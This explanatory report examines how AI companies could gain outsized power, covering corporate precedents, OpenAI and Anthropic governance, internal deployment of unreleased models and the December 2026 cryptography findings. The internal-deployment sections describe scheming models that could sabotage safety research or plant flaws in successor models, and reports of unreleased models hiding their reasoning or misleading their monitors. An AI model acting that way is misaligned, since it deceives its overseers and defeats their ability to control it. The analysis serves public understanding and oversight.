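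The Company also needed people to fight for it. Its officers were British, but the vast majority of its soldiers were Indians, whom it attracted with good pay, pensions and grants of land. Soldiers of the Bengal Army mutinied in 1857, and although the British defeated them, the mutiny ended Company rule. A company that could replace soldiers with machines would not face the danger of mutiny, which matters a great deal to the argument about AI-enabled coups. Mukunda suggests that drones may already have made a quarter of a million soldiers unnecessary. But AI companies sell software to governments that command fleets of armed drones, rather than commanding such fleets themselves, and those governments also have their own soldiers.

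Dalrymple thinks a company can have military power without an army. In 2022 Elon Musk declined to switch on the Starlink satellite service near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly caused a Ukrainian naval drone operation to fail. One owner's judgement about escalation therefore affected a battle. Withholding a service is a much smaller power than conquering a province, but Ukraine could not quickly replace Starlink.

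A further difference is that the Company conquered territory in India, where it faced a collapsing empire in Bengal, but had to lobby, lend and bribe in Britain. If the precedent carries over, a powerful AI company would most endanger countries with weak governments, and its home government might well tolerate what it did to them. That would be a grave harm, but to pose an existential risk the company would also have to overcome its home state, which the East India Company never came close to doing.

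### Sixteen forecasts of global warming

In 2015 journalists uncovered internal memos in which Exxon's scientists had warned managers about global warming since 1977. Historians had studied the wording of these documents, but nobody had systematically compared their projections with the warming that followed until Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*.

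"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by the company's scientists. It included every forecast that gave both future temperatures over time and the rise in carbon dioxide (or other influence on the climate) behind them. This left 16 forecasts, in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the 16, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

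The simplest test compared the forecast warming per decade with the observed warming, from the year of each document to 2019 or the end of the forecast. But a forecast can get the temperature right by luck, if it expects too much carbon dioxide and underestimates the effect. A second test therefore measured how much warming each forecast implied for a given amount of extra heating. For carbon dioxide, that heating in watts per square metre is

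Δ*F* = 5.35 × ln(*C*₁ / *C*₀)

where *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the concentrations at the start and the end. Doubling the concentration gives about 3.7 watts, so the warming implied for a doubling is 3.7 × Δ*T* / Δ*F*. Suppose a forecast has carbon dioxide rising from 340 to 410 parts per million and temperature rising by 0.7°C. The extra heating is 1.0 watt, and the forecast implies about 2.6°C of warming for a doubling.

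Supran and colleagues called a forecast accurate if its difference from the observations was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ten of the 16 passed the first test and 12 passed the second. The headline range of 63 to 83 per cent depends partly on how forecasts are counted. Ten out of 16 is 63 per cent, but if forecasts from the same graph count as one, 10 out of 12 passed the first test, which is 83 per cent. On average the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, and independent models from the same era gave 0.19°C.

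A forecast with wide error bars passes such a test more easily, so the researchers also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's errors with the errors from assuming no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one that does worse than assuming no warming scores below zero. The company's forecasts averaged 67 per cent on the first measure, compared with 69 per cent for 18 academic and government models. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

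### What the company told the public

A 1988 memo described the company's public strategy as being to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". Exxon merged with another oil company, Mobil, in 1999, and the merged company continued in the same way. Supran and colleagues set its statements against its own research:

| Subject | Company scientists | Company in public |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Average skill of 67 per cent | Chief executive Lee Raymond in 1999: "sheer speculation" |
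| Carbon dioxide at 600 rather than 450 parts per million | 1.3°C more warming, by a 1982 forecast | Chief executive Rex Tillerson in 2015: the models are "not that good" |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | About 2000, in documents from 1979 to 1985 | In 2004: uncertainty still limited any judgement of the human role |
| Carbon that people could emit from 2015 to 2100 while keeping warming near 2°C | 251 to 716 billion tonnes | No known warning to investors or consumers |

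The 1982 forecast came from a briefing marked proprietary and for authorised company use only. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect on global temperature, and that date fell within the range Exxon's scientists had predicted. Recent estimates of the remaining carbon budget, 442 to 651 billion tonnes, also fall within the range the scientists had estimated for it.

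Exxon rejects the accusation. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, told reporters that people who say "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions" and that the company's understanding had developed along with other scientists'. In Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*, he added that its climate research had produced nearly 150 public papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed. He also said that critics had recast well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. According to Michigan Public (2023), the company did not address the study's specific findings.

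The study warrants some care. Two of its three authors had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and Oreskes had done 3.5 hours of paid work in 2017 for a law firm that represents some of the plaintiffs. The firm had no part in the study, and Exxon's documents and the temperature records are public, so anyone who doubts the calculation can repeat it. Mobil, which had not made the forecasts, expressed some of the public doubt before 1999, but Raymond was already running Exxon then, and Tillerson later ran the merged company.

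Spitler's point about publication is a good answer to a charge of secrecy. Five of the twelve documents were published papers, and Supran and colleagues themselves conclude that Exxon knew as much as academic and government scientists, but no more. But publication does not explain why the company's leaders dismissed models that their own staff had found reliable. Ed Garvey, who measured carbon dioxide for Exxon in the late 1970s, told Scientific American that nobody had tried to steer his team's research. He said the scientists did good work but the board did not listen. So honest research inside a company does not ensure that the company is honest in public.

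Journalists exposed the memos 38 years after the first warning to Exxon's managers, but this did not lead to restraint. In early 2023, two dozen US cities, counties and states were suing Exxon and other energy companies, and procedural disputes had held up the cases for years. According to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, the company had already won a New York case, which went to trial in 2019, over claims that it had misled people about climate change. Congress and other governments could have limited emissions at any time without the memos, because the basic science was public.

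The study measured how accurate the forecasts were, not how much the denials delayed action, which is far harder to estimate. Exxon could not have caused or stopped global warming alone, because many companies and states sell fossil fuels and almost everybody burns them. Its denials would have done the most damage by helping to keep governments from acting on what independent scientists were telling them. Those scientists could discover the danger without Exxon's help because they could study the same atmosphere. Outsiders have more difficulty discovering a danger that comes from an AI model only its maker can run.

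## OpenAI and Anthropic: can a company bind itself not to abuse its power?

If outsiders cannot examine an AI company's models, the company has to restrain itself, at least until a government restrains it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both tried to write such restraint into their legal structures. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's attempt began in 2015 and has faced the harder tests.

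### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders worried from the start about one company controlling advanced AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives [from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog]*). According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote in 2016 that a victory by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

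In November 2015 Altman proposed a nonprofit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and they agreed to create a for-profit company but could not agree on who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published emails in which Musk asked to appoint four directors, while three other founders would hold one seat each. Musk wrote that this would "unequivocally" give him control at first, but that his share would fall to a quarter of the votes as the board grew to sixteen. However, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so Musk's four appointees could have stopped the board from growing.

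Two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected on 20 September 2017. They told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that Musk himself feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create one. They therefore thought it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and admitted that they had not objected earlier because they hoped to make money within two or three years. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He left the board in February 2018.

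OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection favours its side. But the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, and the emails are good evidence that people building the technology took the danger of private control seriously. They also show that a financial stake can easily keep such people quiet.

### From a charity to a capped profit

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified, and the Charter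 gives outsiders no way to enforce the promise.

The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, explains that usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce such duties.

In March 2019 the founders added a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, which could sell stakes to investors and grant stakes to employees. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. According to OpenAI (2019), only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees would receive profits up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. The multiple was 100 for the first investors.

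TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after generating $1 billion. If an investment *I* generates returns *R* under a cap of *c* times, the investor receives the smaller of *R* and *c* × *I*, and the nonprofit receives the rest:

| Returns on $10 million | Cap of 100 times | Cap of 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Investor $40 million, nonprofit nothing | Investor $40 million, nonprofit nothing |
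| $1 billion | Investor $1 billion, nonprofit nothing | Investor $50 million, nonprofit $950 million |
| $3 billion | Investor $1 billion, nonprofit $2 billion | Investor $50 million, nonprofit $2.95 billion |

Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, Altman apparently said in 2021 that the multiple was in single digits. A cap of 100 times the investment would have made no difference to an ordinarily successful company. It was meant for the case in which a company built AGI and earned far more than any business before it, which is also the case in which private ownership would be most dangerous.

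### The board dismisses Altman

The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. Employees threatened to resign en masse. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year and supplied OpenAI's computing power, promised them all jobs. The board reinstated Altman within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Their replacements came mainly from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

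In 2017 Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought a company on its way to AGI would matter much more than any individual. They were probably right about one person leaving, but in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together, which was enough to defeat the board.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a theory of why this happened. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and make it more profitable by running it in a "dirty" way. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will hardly affect the result, so feels little responsibility for it and sells. The directors foresee this and adopt the dirty strategy themselves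 to keep control. Hart and Zingales suggested protecting the board from shareholders, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic did.

The Harvard chapter argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. They weakened ordinary shareholders but gave valuable stakes to employees and suppliers of computing power, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as shareholders do, and they can also stop the company's work, employees by leaving and suppliers by switching off the servers. Altman had told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would in effect paralyse OpenAI. Employees also had a lot of money at stake. During the crisis, outside investors had considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero, but when some employees sold shares in February 2024, the sale valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

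The chapter presents its account of motives as speculation. Employees might have backed Altman because they thought the directors had made a mistake or had explained themselves badly, and they might have done so even if they had owned no shares. Whatever their motives, the board would have lost, because although it had the legal right to dismiss Altman, it could not run the company without its staff or its supplier.

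The chapter considers paying employees in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and shares that vest after three years will not restrain a researcher whose work might cause harm in twenty years. It also considers a bond that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission, so that straying from it would cost shareholders money, though few investors might buy one. The chapter concludes that citizens who think AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

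### What two attorneys general obtained

In 2024 OpenAI proposed another change of structure, which would have removed the nonprofit from control of the business. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, to stop the plan. It asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles in 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge after prompting from both attorneys general. Jennings has an interest in taking credit, and campaigners had pressed for the same change, but the final plan did differ from the first on the most important point, the nonprofit's control.

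The recapitalisation of October 2025 abolished the profit caps and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Under the caps, investors had first claim on profits up to a limit, and the nonprofit had everything above it. The foundation now has a fixed share of all profits, so it gets more than it would have under the caps if OpenAI does moderately well, and much less if OpenAI becomes as rich as its founders once imagined.

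Under conditions set by both attorneys general, the nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on its board.

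California's agreement with OpenAI goes further. It requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors (California Attorney General, 2025). The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a change at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

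There are still ways around these conditions. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board may decide to give up. The attorney general would get three weeks' notice but no automatic veto. The two boards also overlap. Within a year of the recapitalisation, the nonprofit needed only two directors who did not also sit on the company's board, so most of its directors could be overseeing themselves. The company's compliance officer and outside lawyers train directors who sit on both boards to keep the two roles separate.

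Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's attempt to dismiss Altman is arguably such evidence, but the attempt failed, which makes Weissman's conclusion more plausible. Microsoft also still has influence as a supplier. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's computing but received a contract to supply another $250 billion of it.

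Even so, the nonprofit form made a difference. Jennings could intervene because Delaware law has the attorney general represent a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Had OpenAI begun as an ordinary company, its owners could have reorganised it without persuading either official. The nonprofit structure delayed the change by about a year, kept the nonprofit's right to choose directors and gave the safety committee's powers a legal basis, though it did not prevent the change.

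The conditions also affect the Charter's promise to help a rival. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, noted that a new statement of principles does not mention the promise. In that statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" and wrote that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, and the agreement with California requires the company to publish it. The promise therefore still exists, although OpenAI's leaders no longer emphasise it and nobody has tested it.

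### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages, remove Altman and reverse the 2025 restructuring. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, decided in less than two hours that he had missed the time limits for suing, which were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk announced an appeal, while OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk owned a rival AI company, and in 2017 he had wanted to turn OpenAI into a business himself.

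The verdict removed the biggest legal obstacle to OpenAI selling shares to the public, but it did not settle whether the company had honored its commitments to its donors. In June OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing while remaining "technically under the control of a nonprofit" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It was still private in December 2026 and is expected to list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. New shareholders would be unable to appoint its directors as long as the nonprofit keeps its special shares.

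### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit above it. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

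*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out a weakness in how the duties of Anthropic's trust can be enforced. Anthropic's legal advisers said that the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders can sue the trustees. Stockholders might sue trustees for harming the business, but they would have little reason to sue them for letting it do something profitable and unsafe. OpenAI's nonprofit answers to two attorneys general, whereas Anthropic's trust has no comparable public enforcer.

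Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to sell shares to the public when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes the voting rules in Anthropic's prospectus. Ordinary buyers get one vote per share. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions, although the founders own only about 10 per cent of Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026).

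| Structure | Who chooses the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive | Who receives the profit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | The nonprofit's own board | Nobody |
| OpenAI, 2019 | The nonprofit's own board | Investors and employees up to a cap, then the nonprofit |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The nonprofit's board | All shareholders without limit, including the nonprofit |
| Anthropic, after listing | The trust, for a majority of seats | All shareholders without limit |

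The founders' special vote can expire. If, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears. At least five founders would have to leave, and control would pass on about eighteen months after the fifth departure. This makes permanent rule by the founders less likely, but it could leave them in charge for decades.

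The arrangement blocks the takeover that Hart and Zingales feared, because no bidder can win a vote against the founders. It does less about superstakeholders, such as the thousands of employees whom the listing made rich on paper, and Amazon and Google, which both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing. Selling shares to the public might reduce the pressure from employees, since those who have cashed out lose less if the company slows down. But they can also more easily afford to leave, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive, they might face the same threat that OpenAI's board did.

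Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Angelo (2026) reported in February in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, warned that AI companies could create "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and give a few people outsized political influence. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but this would not reduce their control of Anthropic, because their majority of the votes comes from the special share and not from the stock they would donate.

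### The promise to pause

Anthropic had also promised to pause under certain conditions whatever its rivals did, but it dropped these commitments in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, criticised this decision, among other things, when it organised a statement against the company on 18 November, the day before the listing. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* quotes an open letter from the same week, probably the same text, which condemned a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater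 good".

Some of the criticism came from insiders. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Sharma and Monalisa report in an Indian Express column that he thought neither company was acting responsibly and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Some researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his warning. On the day of the listing, Coxon joined a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI. His resignation drew worldwide attention but did not force a change of course, as the threat of mass resignation at OpenAI had, and the public learned of his concerns only because he chose to speak.

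The best argument for dropping the commitments is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its competitors carry on. Sharma and Monalisa answer that every company can use this argument to consider itself responsible while the race as a whole remains irresponsible. They ask why firms that gain from moving first should decide how fast to go.

Anthropic's financial commitments also make a pause harder. Its prospectus lists more than $600 billion of obligations for computing capacity, including long contracts that it must pay "regardless of actual usage", and reports at the time of the listing put the total near $900 billion. Anthropic had $112 billion in cash in June and raised about $107 billion in November. The payments are spread over years, and it could keep selling its existing models during a pause in training. But customers might move to a rival with better models, and Anthropic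 would still have to pay for the computers it wasn't using.

According to International Business Times, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could cause so much damage that the company could not get insurance to cover it. Liability law would then fail for the reason given in Joy's essay. Anthropic's investors can lose only what they put in, and people who own no shares would bear the remaining losses.

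## Unreleased AI models: what companies can do that the public cannot see

The trustees, officials and shareholders who might restrain an AI company can act only on what they know about its models. Employees usually work with a new model for weeks or months before the public hears of it, and some models never leave the company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that this internal deployment could give a company great power before anyone outside noticed. They wrote for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

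### From internal use to power

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished a speech model, Voice Engine, in late 2022 but didn't make it publicly available until early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. These cases show that delays happen, but not that companies used the time to pull ahead. OpenAI spent part of the Voice Engine delay on safety research.

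Stix and colleagues expected the delays to grow once models could do AI research. A company with a few hundred researchers might gain the equivalent of tens of millions. The models would help build better models, which would then take over the work. The result could be very fast AI progress, known as an intelligence explosion. The leading company would then have reason to stop selling access to its best model, because sales would earn far less than this and would let rivals use the model for their own research.

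The report's sample calculation describes a doubling of the rate of progress as a tripling. It assumes that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so developers can match last year's performance with a third of the computing power. AI researchers then raise the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold. Because these gains multiply, two ordinary years also give a ninefold gain (3 × 3), so the company is working at twice the normal speed. A year's progress therefore takes six months, as the report correctly calculates. Working at three times the normal speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year.

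Outsiders might miss all this because they mostly watch for new data centres and test the models that companies release. A company can improve its software without building a new data centre, and outsiders cannot test a model it has not released. Millions of automated researchers would still need a great deal of computing power, but the company could use the machines that serve its customers.

The last step of the argument, from a technical lead to economic and political power, is a forecast, while the early steps have direct evidence. A company can copy AI workers at will and run them around the clock without strikes, so it could enter almost any industry and undercut firms that employ people. It might also acquire cyberweapons and intelligence analysis as good as a state's without having to answer to voters. Governments could come to depend on the company without anyone planning it, or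 a few insiders could deliberately use its models to seize power.

The same secrecy could also hide a danger that nobody at the company intended. Stix and colleagues call it "scheming" when an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not choose. A scheming system could sabotage safety research or plant flaws in the next model while helping to build it. Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards. For example, companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones.

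### Illustration: a six-month lead after one year

Suppose that one company is six months ahead of its only serious rival, and that AI then makes its research run three times as fast for a year. The leader makes 36 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival gains no speed, it makes 12, so the leader finishes 6 + 36 − 12 = 30 normal-pace months ahead. If the leader works at *s* times the normal speed and the rival at *r* times, the lead after a year is

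6 + 12 × (*s* − *r*) months.

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Lead after a year, in normal-pace months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 for six months, then 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 |

The case in which the rival speeds up after six months is probably the most realistic, because if research accelerates when models become good enough, the rival's research should accelerate when its own models reach that level. By the end of the year, the rival is behind by 18 months of progress at the normal pace, but at its new speed it can cover that distance in six calendar months, so it is still following the same path six months late.

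Fast research alone does not keep a company's lead growing in calendar time. The company also has to stop its rival from speeding up in the same way, or do something irreversible during its six-month lead.

### Rules for dangerous products before anyone sells them

Stix and colleagues looked for industries in which a government supervises a product before it reaches the market. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the health department before it may possess certain pathogens, such as Ebola virus, and must submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. A pesticide maker needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to test a new product. A company that wants to try out a new chemical with a few customers must first persuade the EPA that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. It must also state the largest quantity it will make and the greatest number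 of people it will expose.

The rules are lighter for research on small quantities of a new chemical. The manufacturer assesses the health risks itself and warns everyone who might come into contact with the substance. This is a less encouraging precedent for AI because the company judges its own product. The lighter rules are also reasonable only if small quantities do limited damage, and a frontier model has no obvious equivalent of a small quantity.

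For AI companies, Stix and colleagues recommended:

- testing a model for scheming and dangerous abilities before staff start using it, and not only before release
- written rules on who may use each model and for what, with tighter limits on stronger models
- a technical team to run the tests and a separate board, preferably of outside experts or officials, to decide whether staff may use the model
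- reports to a government agency on what the model can do, how it performed in tests and who has access
- emergency plans drawn up with governments, and protected channels for whistleblowers

They also called for research into "coup evaluations", or tests of whether a model would help a small group seize power. They wanted the public to see only an outline of each company's safeguards, partly because details could intensify the race between companies.

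All of this would be voluntary, although some laws now require companies to disclose internal use. The report suggests that governments could reward openness with better security, energy supplies or faster permits. That might persuade companies with nothing to hide, but executives who meant to exploit a secret lead would be unlikely to appoint a board that could stop them. A footnote in the report also cites OpenAI's experience as a warning that others can overrule or disband such a board.

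### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic kept its best model from the public, roughly as Stix and colleagues had expected, but it also announced that it was doing so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a detailed account of the model's abilities and risks, reported a "striking leap" in its test scores. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement on 7 April, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of notes on the system card. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without putting it on general sale.

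Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems before attackers acquired similar tools. The launch partners in this programme, *Project Glasswing*, included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Google, a direct competitor, was also a partner, contrary to the theory's prediction that a leader would keep its model from all its rivals.

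Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would join. In October Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiled the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Partners had reported many more flaws, but they had also begun spending much more on the search, so nobody could tell how much of the increase was due to the model.

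*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also found an improvement, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown a similar improvement. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both models "substantially exceeded" the institute's February estimate that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months.

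By mid-May, outside tests suggested that a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing attacks, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Epoch AI still rated Mythos Preview well above the standard GPT-5.5 at writing attacks, so the two companies may not have been exactly level. But Anthropic's clear public lead in this field seems to have lasted only weeks. In late June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reported that the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, seemed to think such abilities could no longer be confined to well-meaning users.

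### Models that stay inside

Anthropic told the public about Mythos Preview when it started sharing the model, but it disclosed another model, which it called Model 2, only in a risk report in August 2026. Staff were using Model 2 "heavily" for coding, generating data and largely autonomous work. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release.

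*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of general ability, or about a month of progress. It did much better on a test of finding the causes of problems from Anthropic's own work, solving 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 for Mythos Preview and 50.3 for the later Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85. Mowshowitz suspected that the company had specialised Model 2 for internal work. If so, Anthropic kept for itself a model that was modestly better at AI research than anything it sold.

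On 24 November Axios reported a much larger gap. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says that Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more capable than the public ones. Many employees reportedly doubted that their companies could release these models safely, and some wanted training to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* recounts that some models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, and that in some tests staff had found it difficult or impossible to keep control.

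Inc. Russia pointed out that outsiders cannot measure the gap these employees described. Anonymous sources may exaggerate, and a reputation for secret power could help a company attract investors, though it did not obviously help Anthropic, whose shares fell below their offer price before trading opened that day. Some of the evidence can be checked, however. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Anyone with the training can read a published proof, so the companies clearly had models with exceptional mathematical ability before the public could use them.

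### The cryptography statement of December 2026

That ability has practical uses, because the codes that protect bank payments, private messages and state secrets depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of these codes in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

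OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the discoveries first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Three days before the companies' statement, the government cited the discoveries when it called for a faster move to post-quantum codes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years early.

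OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected codes and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that they have also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and begun adding safeguards to stop those models from developing similar attacks. Withholding the methods protects people and doesn't stop other organisations from following the advice to change codes. But without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how long the companies had this knowledge to themselves.

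The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their research into weaknesses in cryptography. The companies' statement suggested that they were continuing, arguing that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries" (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). If the report is right, two companies appear to have kept working on a matter of national security after the responsible agency asked them to stop. Their argument may still be sound, since defenders need to know which codes will fail.

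### Is one company running away?

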